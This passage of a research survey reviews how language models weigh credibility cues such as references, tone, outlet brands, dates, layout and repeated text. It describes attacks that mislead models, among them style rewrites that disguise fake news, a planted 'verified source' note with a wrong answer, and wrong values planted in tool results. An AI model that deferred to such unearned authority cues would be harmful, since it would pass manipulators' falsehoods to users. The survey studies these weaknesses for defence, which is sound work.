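Leite and colleagues used larger datasets of political and celebrity news labelled true or false. They asked language models such as GPT-3.5 a separate question about each cue, for example whether the article makes sensationalist claims, and combined the answers into a verdict. Twelve of the 19 cues were statistically associated with whether the article was true. The combined verdicts performed 86.7% as well as the best classifier trained on labelled articles. They did 63% better than that kind of classifier when it was trained on one subject, such as politics, and tested on another, such as gossip.

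Srba and colleagues offer no better evidence that the cues carry information and that some of it survives a change of subject. Their experiment also suggests that using a single likelihood ratio for references would be misleading, since expert citations helped mainly with entertainment news and the credibility of the source helped mainly with politics. No small group of cues accounted for the result, which fits the theory that modest weights should be spread over many cues.

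A cue's value can change over time even if nobody is copying it. Ji and colleagues followed posts about climate change and genetically modified organisms on the Chinese platform Weibo from 2010 to 2020. Cues in the text, such as sentiment, remained useful, although the best one differed between the two subjects. Account features held up worse, and an account's popularity did not correlate significantly with misinformation about modified organisms in any year. Qureshi and Malick, by contrast, found that a user's influence was a good sign of a credible tweet. These conflicting results make popularity a doubtful substitute for a record of accuracy.

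References have received surprisingly little of this scrutiny. The survey's studies under that heading mostly measure how credible readers find an article or which way an outlet leans politically. Baier and colleagues, for example, showed that readers find news articles with explicit citations more credible. None of the studies compares how often accurate and inaccurate pages cite sources, which a likelihood ratio requires, so they provide no measured rates to replace the 80% and 20% in the first section's example.

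Wording could plausibly carry some information about accuracy. Grieve and Woodfield compared true and false stories by Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who invented some of his reporting. The false stories contained less information per sentence and sounded less confident, presumably because Blair had fewer facts to put in them. But the comparison covers only one reporter, and a language model can now invent any number of details and state them confidently.

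Even an informative cue is useful only if software can recognise it. Milner and colleagues report F1 scores for the classifiers in their fact-checkers' tool. F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier for subjective sentences scored 0.78 in English. The one that separates objective reporting from opinion and satire averaged 0.49 across nine languages, and the one for 23 persuasion techniques averaged 0.24. A model that relies on cues it recognises this poorly adds its own errors to those already in the text.

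### Style as a marker of the publisher

In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) found that writing style was much better at identifying hyperpartisan articles and satire than fake news. They used 1,627 articles from nine political publishers, three each from the mainstream, the far left and the far right. Professional journalists had fact-checked every article and found 299 to be fake. A classifier that used only writing style separated hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78 and satire from both with an F1 of 0.81, but it separated fake news from real news with an F1 of only 0.46.

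The two results fit together because 97% of the fake articles came from hyperpartisan publishers. Style indicated the kind of outlet, which was a rough guide to an article's accuracy. A reader who distrusted the hyperpartisan style would have avoided nearly all the fakes, but would also have rejected whatever those publishers reported correctly. The left-wing and right-wing articles resembled each other in style more than either resembled the mainstream, so a reader couldn't have used style to decide which side to believe.

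In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that built ConflictingQA, tested what happens when the link between a cue and the truth is reversed between training and testing. They used 16 datasets and four cues: sentiment, subjective style, topic and how predictable the wording is. For example, if the false articles in the training set were mostly negative in tone, the false ones in the test set would be mostly positive.

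For style, the accuracy of DeBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained as a detector, fell on eight of the 16 datasets, stayed the same on five and rose on three. On one dataset it fell from 97.8% to 14.1%. Some of the test sets look very small, since 71.4% and 92.9% match 10 and 13 right answers out of 14, so the individual figures are unreliable. Still, the mixed results suggest that style mattered a great deal in some datasets and hardly at all in others.

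The researchers then used a language model to add cues deliberately, for example by making texts more formal or their vocabulary more complex. Trained detectors that had averaged between 77% and 80% on the original articles mostly fell below 20%. Any detector that relies on a cue was bound to do worse, because the experiment reverses the cue's meaning between training and test. The drop shows that the detectors put heavy weight on the cues, but it doesn't estimate how often real manipulators would succeed.

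Llama 3 and Mistral, two language models that received only instructions, lost at most about a tenth of their accuracy, but they had started at only 58.8% and 53.9%. Wan, Wu and colleagues therefore found both problems that the theory predicts. Models that relied heavily on cues did well until the cues changed, while the more stable models did poorly throughout.

### When a language model rewrites the text

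The standard experiment on rewriting comes from *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023), which tested thirteen detectors on articles about politics and celebrities. GPT-3.5 rewrote the fake articles in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, following a one-sentence instruction that named the publisher. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for four of the detectors before and after the rewriting. RoBERTa is a small language model that the researchers trained on labelled articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 received only instructions, and SheepDog is the researchers' own detector.

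| Detector | PolitiFact (politics) | GossipCop (celebrities) | LUN (politics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87 → 76 | 74 → 71 | 82 → 52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70 → 42 | 56 → 40 | 80 → 60 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 63 → 33 | 54 → 26 | 71 → 33 |
| SheepDog | 88 → 81 | 76 → 74 | 93 → 86 |

Llama 2 lost the most, 38 points on the LUN dataset. A detector that gave every article in a balanced set the same label would score 33. After the rewriting, Llama 2 did no better than that, and it did worse on GossipCop.

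Manipulators gain from making false text read like CNN, but they have little to gain from rewriting accurate reports as tabloid stories. Other test sets in the same paper suggest that the tabloid rewriting matters. RoBERTa scored 52 on LUN when GPT-3.5 imitated the *National Enquirer* for the real articles, and 68 when it imitated *The Sun*, a British tabloid. Imitating *The New York Times* instead of CNN for the fake articles changed the score by about one point. The harm from disguised fakes alone is therefore probably smaller than the drop from both changes together.

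SheepDog's results on unaltered articles are the most direct evidence on whether a classifier loses useful signal by ignoring tone. Wu and colleagues trained it to disregard tone by giving the same verdict to an article and to versions rewritten in neutral and sensational styles. This caused no loss of accuracy on unaltered articles. SheepDog scored 88.4% on PolitiFact and 75.8% on GossipCop, compared with 88.0% and 75.5% for the best rival on each. On LUN it scored 93.1%, nearly nine points above the best rival.

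The researchers attribute the gain on LUN to publishers that appear only in the test set, whose habits the other detectors couldn't have learned. But they also say the articles were split randomly into training and test sets, which makes this explanation less certain. SheepDog also had the advantage of training on more versions of each article and on a language model's notes about why the false ones were false. Even so, the comparison suggests that in these datasets a trained detector could learn little from style that it couldn't learn from the rest of the text.

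#### Newer models

In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) repeated the attack on three small models with no special training: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Averaged over four versions of the attack, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level. The most damaging version cut Llama's accuracy on LUN from 87% to 37%. The models' stated confidence on that dataset stayed near 95%, so a user relying on it would have had no warning.

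The researchers also rewrote both true and false articles in the same tone, testing one tone at a time. Neutral and objective versions hardly affected how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Sensational and emotional versions reduced accuracy to between 58% and 83% of the original. Singh and colleagues suggest that an alarmist tone makes every article look fake. If so, the models penalise a sensational tone heavily but give little credit for a neutral one. The first section recommended this pattern for a cue that nearly every page can display, but here it led the models to reject accurate articles.

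Disguised fakes fooled the models to some extent. In a balanced set, a model that caught every fake would be right half the time even if it rejected every real article. Since accuracy fell as low as 31% on GossipCop, the models must have accepted more than a third of the disguised fakes there. But they were right about only 60% of the unaltered GossipCop articles, so they may have accepted many of those fakes even without the disguise. Singh and colleagues don't separate the errors on true articles from those on false ones. They also warn that GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and that the sensational ones may be so unusual that they would confuse the models on any task.

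Results for larger models look different. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge 1,800 real articles from GossipCop without looking anything up. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 20.9% of the entertainment stories and 12.1% of the hard news fake, and DeepSeek did so for 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude and Gemini rarely called real articles fake, and their error rates were similar for both kinds of news.

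Lai then had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment stories as hard news. If the models had been reacting to tone, their error rates should have dropped. DeepSeek's stayed at 10%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. That rise reflects seven new errors and two corrections, which could easily be chance. Lai also found that DeepSeek changed its verdict on 94 of 249 articles when she ran the same prompt again.

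Lai read the models' explanations for 85 of the errors. The most common objection was that claims about someone's private life can't be verified, followed by distrust of entertainment journalism as a genre. A publisher can't overcome either objection by adopting a neutral tone. This makes unreliable stories harder to disguise, but it also hurts accurate gossip columnists.

Lai's figures also give a rough idea of how much a model can learn from text alone. DeepSeek recognised 51.3% of a separate set of 347 fake entertainment articles, but it also called 17.5% of the real ones fake. A verdict of "fake" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, and a verdict of "real" has one of about 1.7. If a reader starts with even odds and DeepSeek calls an article real, the probability that it is real rises to about 63%. That figure reflects everything the model took from the article, including its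 plausibility, so the cues alone can't be much more informative for this kind of news.

### What human readers go by

Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models largely ignored references, and they suggest that developers might train models to agree more closely with human judgements of evidence. That would be an improvement only if people judge evidence well.

In *How Do Users Evaluate the Credibility of Web Sites?* (2003), B. J. Fogg and colleagues had more than 2,600 people each compare two live websites on the same kind of topic, such as health or finance, and say which was more credible and why. The researchers categorised over 2,400 of the comments. The site's look came up most often, in 46% of them, followed by how it organised its information, in 28%. About 14% mentioned whether the information was accurate, and about 9% mentioned the tone of the writing.

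The comments record what people noticed, which may not be what swayed them. In the health information study cited in the first section, design had a much smaller share. Fogg and colleagues also didn't test whether the sites people preferred were more accurate. A polished site took money and skill in 2003, so polish may have been a better sign of a serious publisher than it is now. Health and finance experts in a companion study focused much less on design and more on who ran the site and the quality of its information.

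Other studies in Srba and colleagues' survey show a similar gap between experienced readers and everyone else. Piccolo and colleagues asked people about 28 cues and found that the presence of links, the publisher and the author contributed most to their judgements. Academics and students also ranked logical fallacies and clickbait titles highly, but social media users didn't consider them important. Those were the two in-text cues that held up in the study of 40 articles. This comparison draws on two small studies, but it gives little reason to train a model on typical readers' preferences.

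#### Citations that have nothing to do with the answer

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested people's trust in references directly. They built a website where 303 people each asked ten questions of their own, which ChatGPT answered. The site showed each participant no citations, one, or five. Some participants saw citations from a web search on the answer, and others saw random ones taken from other people's questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

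Ding and colleagues report that people rated answers with citations higher than answers without them, even when the citations were random. People trusted random citations less than relevant ones, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. If readers of web pages behave the same way, an author gains as much trust by inventing one reference as by inventing five.

Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, about 10%, and rated those answers lower. Participants chose whether to check, so they may have done so because they already doubted the answer. Hovering is also a very weak check, since it shows only an address.

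Even so, this checking may have been enough to expose the random citations. Where participants had checked them, the average rating was 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. In the other nine out of ten cases, participants gave credit for the citation without checking it. A model trained on these ratings would also learn to credit citations without checking them.

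#### Leaving the page

In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared how ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants compared pages about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the main professional body for American paediatricians, with tens of thousands of members. The College is a far smaller group that broke away in 2002 over the Academy's support for adoption by same-sex couples.

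All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's page more reliable. Only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did, and most of the students preferred the College. The College's page had the usual cues, including references, a professional layout and an official-sounding name. The students and many of the historians stayed on it and read carefully. The fact-checkers left it almost at once and searched in new browser tabs for what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading.

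The researchers chose sites that could mislead a careful reader, so the results don't show how well the cues work on ordinary pages. The groups were also small. But the historians, who were experts at evaluating documents, did worse than people who read less of the page, which is good reason to doubt that close attention to a page makes up for not knowing who wrote it.

The fact-checkers also relied on cues. They trusted the reputations of the news sites and reference works they found in their searches, and gave little weight to anything the College had written about itself. For a language model, the difference between what a source writes about itself and what others write about it matters more than the difference between in-text cues and source labels. A label such as "American College of Pediatricians" is accurate but misleads a reader who doesn't look it up. A model that must answer from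 five passages alone is in the same position as the students, however carefully it reads.

### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers how a novice who cannot judge a subject directly might decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He discusses five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by people who know the field (including their credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their past records.

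Goldman thinks novices can learn from how a debate goes even if they don't understand the arguments. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns that this evidence is risky because practised debaters can seem better informed than they are. Pages with impressive but impossible statistics can mislead readers in the same way.

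Goldman is also cautious about relying on the number of experts who agree. Another expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Suppose each of two sources is right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no question. If the sources judge independently and agree, their likelihood ratios of 4 multiply to 16, so a reader who began with even odds should be 94% confident. If the second source simply repeats the first, its agreement has a ratio of 1 and the reader should stay at 80%. If it copies half the time and judges for itself the other half, its agreement has a ratio of 1.5 and the reader should be 86% confident. The reader therefore needs to know how often the sources copy, but a novice can rarely know this.

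Past records seem the most promising of the five. Goldman argues that a novice may not understand a claim when an expert makes it but can sometimes check it easily later. For example, a novice who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look at the sky on the day an astronomer predicted. Novices can use such cases to learn which experts to trust on questions that nobody outside the field can check.

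Goldman's novice relies on indirect evidence because direct evidence is out of reach. A language model with a search tool is less limited, since it can open the works that a page cites, trace repeated claims to a common origin, and compare a site's old predictions with what happened. Goldman's account therefore implies that such a model should use credentials and references mainly as a starting point and give more weight to what it finds by following them. This assumes that the model checks. The models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment gave credit to impossible statistics, though they could often recognise them when asked to check.

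#### Imitated credentials

Neil Levy is less hopeful about the evidence Goldman's novice depends on. In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), he argues that people who reject well-supported science are often responding reasonably to a misleading environment, a problem he calls epistemic pollution. Some journals with scholarly titles publish almost anything for a fee, and some advocacy groups name themselves like research institutes. Laypeople can't easily tell them from real journals and institutes.

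Imitation leads some people to trust fake journals and institutes. Others learn that fakes exist and become less willing to trust the genuine ones, which can't easily prove that they are different. In the terms of the first section, the likelihood ratio of a credential falls towards 1. Levy therefore puts more hope in cleaning up the information environment than in teaching individuals to be more critical, and he doubts that laypeople do better by researching a subject for themselves.

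Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers partly answer Levy. They worked on the same polluted web as the students and needed only a few searches to find out what the College was. But they succeeded because independent sites had described it accurately. A model that checks a source by searching for it also depends on independent sites, and a manipulator who expects the search can write some of the pages it finds. A few reassuring pages about an obscure institute could be enough to mislead the model, because little else may have been written about it.

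Since a language model can check more than a person would, Levy's argument is therefore a reason to ask what each check would miss. If the model only confirms that a cited paper exists, an author can't invent references but can still cite a journal that publishes anything for a fee. If the model also reads the paper to check whether it supports the claim, the author needs one that does, and may have to pay for it.

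Each of these checks makes the cue harder to fake. According to the theory in the previous section, a reference that a model has opened and read can therefore deserve more weight than one it has only counted. How much more depends on how easily a manipulator can produce a paper that passes these checks.

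## Controlled tests of how much weight models give the cues

References, tone and reputation carry some information about accuracy. To measure how much weight language models give them, researchers show a model two passages that disagree, change one cue and check whether the answer changes. If nothing else differs between the two trials, any change in the answer comes from the cue.

### References and tone

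Wan and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2024 with ConflictingQA, their set of contested questions and real web pages. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only pages whose stance two language models classified the same way. Their tests of Llama 2, an open model Meta released in 2023, used 238 questions and 2,208 passages averaging 365 words.

In each trial, the model read a question, one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", then had to answer in one word using only the text provided. The researchers scored each passage by its win-rate, the share of its trials in which the model gave that passage's answer. For example, if a "yes" passage faces eight "no" passages, each in both orders, and the model answers "yes" in 12 of the 16 trials, the passage's win-rate is 75%. Using both orders cancels out any bias towards whichever passage comes first.

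The researchers first looked at which features of the original pages predicted a high win-rate. Readability and vocabulary variety did not predict it in any of the five models. How closely a passage matched the question was a strong predictor in every model except GPT-4, for which the analysis covered only 38 passages.

Pages that match the question closely may also be better in other ways, so Wan and colleagues edited the "yes" passages. They had Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model, add scientific references or make the text more objective, technical or confident. In another version they added the name and phone number of an invented author. Other edits made the passage more relevant to the question by adding keywords, an opening line that named the question, or a sentence that stated the answer. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end to measure how much the win rate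 changes after an edit that should not matter.

Compared with the control, the style edits, including added references and a more objective tone, had a neutral or negative effect. The relevance edits raised the win-rate substantially. A model can reasonably respond to the relevance edit that adds a sentence stating the answer, since it makes the passage clearer and might sway a careful reader too. But the edit that names the question adds no information, so a model that favors a passage because of it is making a mistake.

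The edits are weaker evidence of how models treat references than they seem. Claude wrote the references under an instruction not to change the content, so they reflected no research by the page's author. A model that valued real references but recognised these as empty would give the same result as a model that ignored references altogether. Telling the two apart would require a third version of each passage, with references that supported its claims.

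Wan and colleagues describe the result as a gap between models and human readers, but they don't think the remedy is obvious. They doubt that users want a model to choose their sources, and they note that people disagree about which websites are credible. They suggest telling the model which sources are trustworthy, or searching only trustworthy sources, though either approach would leave the choice to whoever decides which sources qualify.

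All five models date from 2023. Pradhan and Goley's 2026 experiment suggests that newer models do respond to signs of rigour, since adding statistics changed their estimates even when the numbers were impossible. But those models were estimating a quantity from workplace messages, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat references on competing web pages.

### Generic source labels

For their experiment with plain tables, in which only the source labels changed, Schuster and colleagues created 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about 373 invented people, companies, buildings and other entities. The two facts in a pair were equally plausible and differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The sources were invented government agencies, newspapers, people and social media accounts, so the models couldn't rely on what they knew about a real source. All thirteen models were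 open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters.

The researchers first showed a model the two facts without labels and recorded the probability it gave to each. They then added the labels and measured the change. If a fact's probability rises from 50% to 60% when it gets a government label and its rival gets a social media label, the model has a 10-point preference for the government label. Measuring the change keeps any preference the model already had for one of the facts out of the result.

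All thirteen models preferred a fact with any of the four labels to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals, whether named people or social media accounts. Eleven models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with higher circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age or sex had only a weak effect.

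Nothing in these pairs shows which fact is true, so a cautious model would decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as a third option, but most models still chose one of the two facts most of the time. One version of OLMo-2, an open research model, gave the third option a probability of 0.2%. The highest probability was 59.4%, from a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and it fell to 45.8% when the researchers added source labels. The labels apparently gave that model enough reason to answer, though they didn't show which fact was true.

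An earlier experiment, *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning* (Chiang and Lee, 2024), found much less effect. It used 355 questions from ConflictingQA and 125 new ones about things that don't exist, such as a project to edit the genes of leopards. Chiang and Lee told each model that one passage came from Wikipedia and the other from WordPress, which hosts mostly personal blogs, and then swapped the two labels. When models had to explain their answers, the swap made no significant difference to any of them. With one-word answers, three models leaned significantly towards Wikipedia, but Claude 3 Sonnet leaned towards WordPress. Labelling the passages as CNN and NaturalNews, a site known for fake news, gave similar results.

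Yet when Chiang and Lee asked the same models directly, the models said Wikipedia was more trustworthy. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, a model named one source as more credible but favoured the other when choosing between facts. Wan and colleagues found little relation between a model's credibility rating for a passage and the passage's win-rate. Developers therefore can't find out how much weight a model gives a cue just by asking it.

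### The words "verified source"

Newer models can be very sensitive to labels. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, sometimes adding a note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They measured what percentage of a model's correct answers became wrong when the note was added, counting only answers that their software could read.

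| Model | Correct without the note | Correct answers reversed by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 75% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 77% | 65.4% |
| OLMo-2 (32B) | 82% | 82.8% |
| OLMo-3.1 (32B) | 47% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 90% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 44.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 0.6% |

In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion reversed the fewest answers and the "verified source" note reversed the most. A user's claim to be a domain expert usually had less effect than that note. When a self-described expert gave the same wrong answer, Grok's rate of wrong answers rose by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 79.6 for the verified source. But OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

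Whether a model should switch depends on how often such sources are right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model and the source make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the model should adopt the source's answer only if the source is right more often than the model is. GPT-5.4 should then switch only if the source is right more than 92% of the time, and Qwen3.5 only if it is right more than 75% of the time. A source that someone has really verified might be that accurate. But anyone can type the words "verified source", and the note gave the models no other reason to believe the claim.

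Gemini barely responded to the note, although the software could read only 77% of its answers, compared with over 90% for the other models. Its result shows that a model can resist a false endorsement. But Gemini already answered 97% of the questions correctly, so the test could hardly show whether it would accept a correction when it needed one. Kumar and Chopra make a similar point about their whole method, which counts the harm done by false notes, and recommend that future tests also measure how well models use correct ones.

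The researchers then examined the open-weight models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They found one pattern that went with endorsements from a source and another that went with endorsements from a user. In three models, removing the source pattern lowered agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user pattern lowered it by at most 11. Training a model to stop agreeing with its users may therefore do little to reduce its deference to sources.

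Removing a related pattern for endorsements in general cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2%, but GPT-OSS's agreement fell only from 59.9% to 44.0%. Tests of general knowledge and arithmetic detected no loss of accuracy, though they were too small to rule out losses of several points. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the altered models still benefited from correct sources, which a developer would need to know before using the method.

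### Real news brands

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested seven vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles that were identical except for the outlet's name or logo at the top. Four outlets had strong reputations, including Reuters and the BBC, and four were tabloids, including *The Sun* and the *National Enquirer*. They also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One had named sources and public records, and the other had red flags such as anonymous sources and sensational wording.

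The researchers asked each model whether the screenshot showed a credible, trustworthy news source. The table gives the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned to "yes" rather than "no", converted from their reported average scores.

| Outlet | Well-sourced article | Article with red flags |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reputation | 99% | 83% |
| Tabloid | 27% | 1% |

Good sourcing raised the model's scores by about the same amount for both kinds of outlet, but the outlet's name had a larger effect. The brand outweighed the content in five of the seven models, and the web domain did so in four. Layout outweighed the content only in the smallest InternVL model, and neither an author's byline nor authoritative attributions within the text did so in any model.

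The question partly explains this result, because it asks about the source rather than the article's claims. Someone who sees a poorly sourced story under a BBC logo could reasonably answer that the BBC is a credible source while doubting the story. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answers depended on the content, and the brand had almost no effect. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect of the brand by 89%. But models don't always follow such instructions. Liao and Cao cite research by Khan and colleagues on twelve language models whose source preferences persisted despite explicit requests to ignore them.

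Some of this weight is probably deserved. The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets on factual reporting, but with so few outlets the confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 1.00. The model also gave the *Daily Mail* a positive score, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low. Liao and Cao consider most of the model's reliance on brands justified but are concerned about the cases where it goes wrong.

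A manipulator could exploit even the justified weight models give to cues, by putting a weak story under a trusted outlet's logo. The domain name was no safer in this experiment, because the models saw it only as part of the image and not as an address supplied by a search system.

### Repetition

Source labels have much less effect when one side's text appears twice. Schuster and colleagues tested this by setting a fact from a government agency against a conflicting fact from social media, and presented the social media side in three ways:

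- two identical tables from two different accounts
- one table that named both accounts
- two identical tables from the same account

Two tables from different accounts moved the models' preferences by 33.9 points on average, and two tables from the same account moved them by 30.0 points. In both cases, every model now favoured the social media fact. But one table that named both accounts moved the preferences by only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government. The models responded mostly to how often the text appeared, and very little to how many people vouched for it.

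This is backwards, because a second account can corroborate a claim in a way that a second copy can't. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order of sources.

The researchers then trained one small model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, to ignore the repetition. They kept an unaltered copy as a "teacher" and trained a second copy as a "student". The teacher was given each pair of conflicting tables once. The student was given the same pair both with and without one of the tables repeated, and was penalised whenever its probabilities differed from the teacher's. Four-fifths of the penalty applied to the version with repetition, and the rest applied to the version without it, to preserve the model's original preferences.

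The training used 1,500 pairs about 12 entities, with newspapers and named people as sources. The tests used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media accounts as sources. The researchers also told the trained model to consider the sources' credibility, so the results reflect both the training and the instruction.

| Gemma-3-4B, in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
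| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repetition on that preference | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Effect of repetition on that preference | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the comparison with no source and 78.3% in the comparison with social media. The student model kept 72.5% of its original preference in the first comparison and strengthened it in the second. The training therefore transferred to kinds of source the student hadn't seen.

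It is less clear how well the method would work on the web. In this experiment, a program could have solved the problem by deleting identical tables. Copied web pages usually differ in wording, and deleting similar pages without checking their sources would also remove independent corroboration. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the training works in more realistic settings.

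### Dates, layout and tool results

Of the features Chiang and Lee tested, publication date had the most consistent effect. They dated the "yes" and "no" passages four years apart, one April 2020 and the other April 2024, then swapped the dates. GPT-4 Turbo, told the current date and asked for a one-word answer, answered "no" to 92.8% of the questions about invented things when the "no" passage was newer and to 20.0% when the "yes" passage was newer. Several models wrote that they were relying on the more recent source.

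Preferring newer pages makes sense for questions whose answers change, such as the size of an animal population. But on many pages the date is only a line of text that a manipulator can easily change, and it is one of the cues with a large effect on the answer.

Page layout also affected some models. Chiang and Lee showed four models screenshots of the two passages, one as plain text on a page and the other in a professionally designed template. Claude 3 Haiku answered "no" to 79.2% of the questions when the "no" passage had the better design, and to 10.4% when the "yes" passage had it. The other two Claude 3 models showed the same tendency, but GPT-4o didn't. Giving the models the text along with the screenshots weakened or removed the effect.

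Haiku's explanations never mentioned the design. Instead, Haiku misread the plain page, attributed sentences to the wrong page, or changed a sentence so that it supported the other side. The design may have affected how well Haiku read the pages rather than how much it trusted them. Either way, a page's owner would benefit from improving its layout. Giving the model the text may fix a reading problem, but misplaced trust would need training or a different weighting rule.

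The type of message that contains a claim might also affect a model's answer. Search results often reach a model as tool results, which are messages that contain a program's output. Bronder (2026) tested whether the message type matters in three small studies of Claude Opus 5, reported in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* The model had to give the colour code of an invented item or abstain, and Bronder planted a wrong code in the conversation.

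In the first study, Claude gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in none of the 22 usable trials when it appeared in one of Claude's own earlier messages. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 for tool results and 0 of 24 for Claude's own messages. Claude seemed to give tool results more authority than its own messages.

In the third study, Bronder tested plain text more fairly. He told Claude in advance to read two records, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and put both in the user's final message. Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it, and in all 60 when the plain text did. The tool result therefore had no advantage over text that the user had asked Claude to read. The earlier difference may have arisen because only the tool result answered the request to look something up.

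Bronder also tested two possible remedies. In the first study, he added fields to the record, including one that marked it as unchecked. Claude still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, and when the record was correct, it gave the right code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. In a separate run, he gave Claude a tool that could check the answer. Claude used it in all 144 conversations and was never wrong, though the tool was free to use and always accurate.

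These studies cover one model and one artificial task, and the rate for tool results halved in four days for unknown reasons. Claude had no evidence that the planted code was wrong, so adopting it may have been a sensible way to complete the task. Bronder concludes only that the model is sensitive to how a message is put together. His third study also gives reason for caution about the other experiments here, since a cue can look powerful when its only competitor is weak.

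### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement between the tests comes from what else the model can base its answer on. In ConflictingQA, the model sees an added reference or a more neutral tone alongside hundreds of words of argument on each side. Schuster and colleagues gave the models tables that differed in only one fact, so the label was the only reason to choose between them. In the trivia test, the model had only the note and its own memory to go on. The same cue can therefore seem negligible in one test and decisive in another, even if the model treats it the same way.

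The studies also measure different outcomes. Chiang and Lee counted changed answers, while Schuster and colleagues recorded changes in probability. If swapping two labels moves the probability of "no" from 85% to 75%, the answer stays the same, so a count of changed answers misses the effect. The models' preference for Wikipedia may therefore have been real but too small to reverse many answers. But this can't explain why Claude 3 Sonnet leaned the other way.

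The instructions probably matter too. Wan and colleagues told models to use only the text provided, and Chiang and Lee did much the same, to keep the models' own opinions out of the answers. But a model that follows this instruction strictly may also ignore what it knows about Wikipedia's reliability. Liao and Cao asked about the source itself, which invites the model to use that knowledge.

The effect of a model's age is harder to assess, because older and newer models were tested differently. The trivia experiment includes one fairly direct comparison, in which the verified-source note reversed about 83% of correct answers from both OLMo-2 and its successor, OLMo-3.1. Grok and Gemini, two commercial models from the same period, were at opposite extremes. A developer's training methods may therefore matter more than a model's age.

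### From a measured preference to the right weight

A test with two documents can show how much a cue changes a model's answer, but it rarely shows whether the cue deserves that much weight. Schuster and colleagues' experiment uses invented facts, so its questions have no true answer, and many of the questions in ConflictingQA have no agreed answer. To judge whether a model gives a cue the right weight, a developer has to compare that weight with the cue's likelihood ratio on real pages.

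The probabilities can be roughly converted into the likelihood ratio a model implicitly gives a cue. If a model starts with even odds between two facts, a 10-point preference takes it to 60% against 40%, as if the cue had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. By this conversion, Gemma-3-4B treated a government label as having a ratio of about 3.9 compared with no source, but only about 1.15 compared with social media. The experiment wasn't designed to measure how often pages with and without such labels are accurate, so we can't tell from it whether 3.9 is too high.

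For some cues, the right ratio is known without any data on accuracy. A second copy of a table from the same account has a ratio of 1 because it adds no new evidence, and so does an opening line that repeats the user's question. Before its training, Gemma-3-4B treated the copy as having a ratio of about 4.5. In these cases, the experiments do show that the models gave a cue too much weight.

References, brands and dates are different, because they could have a ratio well above 1 on real pages. To find the right weight for them, researchers would need questions with known answers and pages that carry the cues as often as search results do. They would also need to vary the kind of question, because a date should have a large effect when the facts change quickly and almost none when they don't, and a single average weight would be wrong for both.

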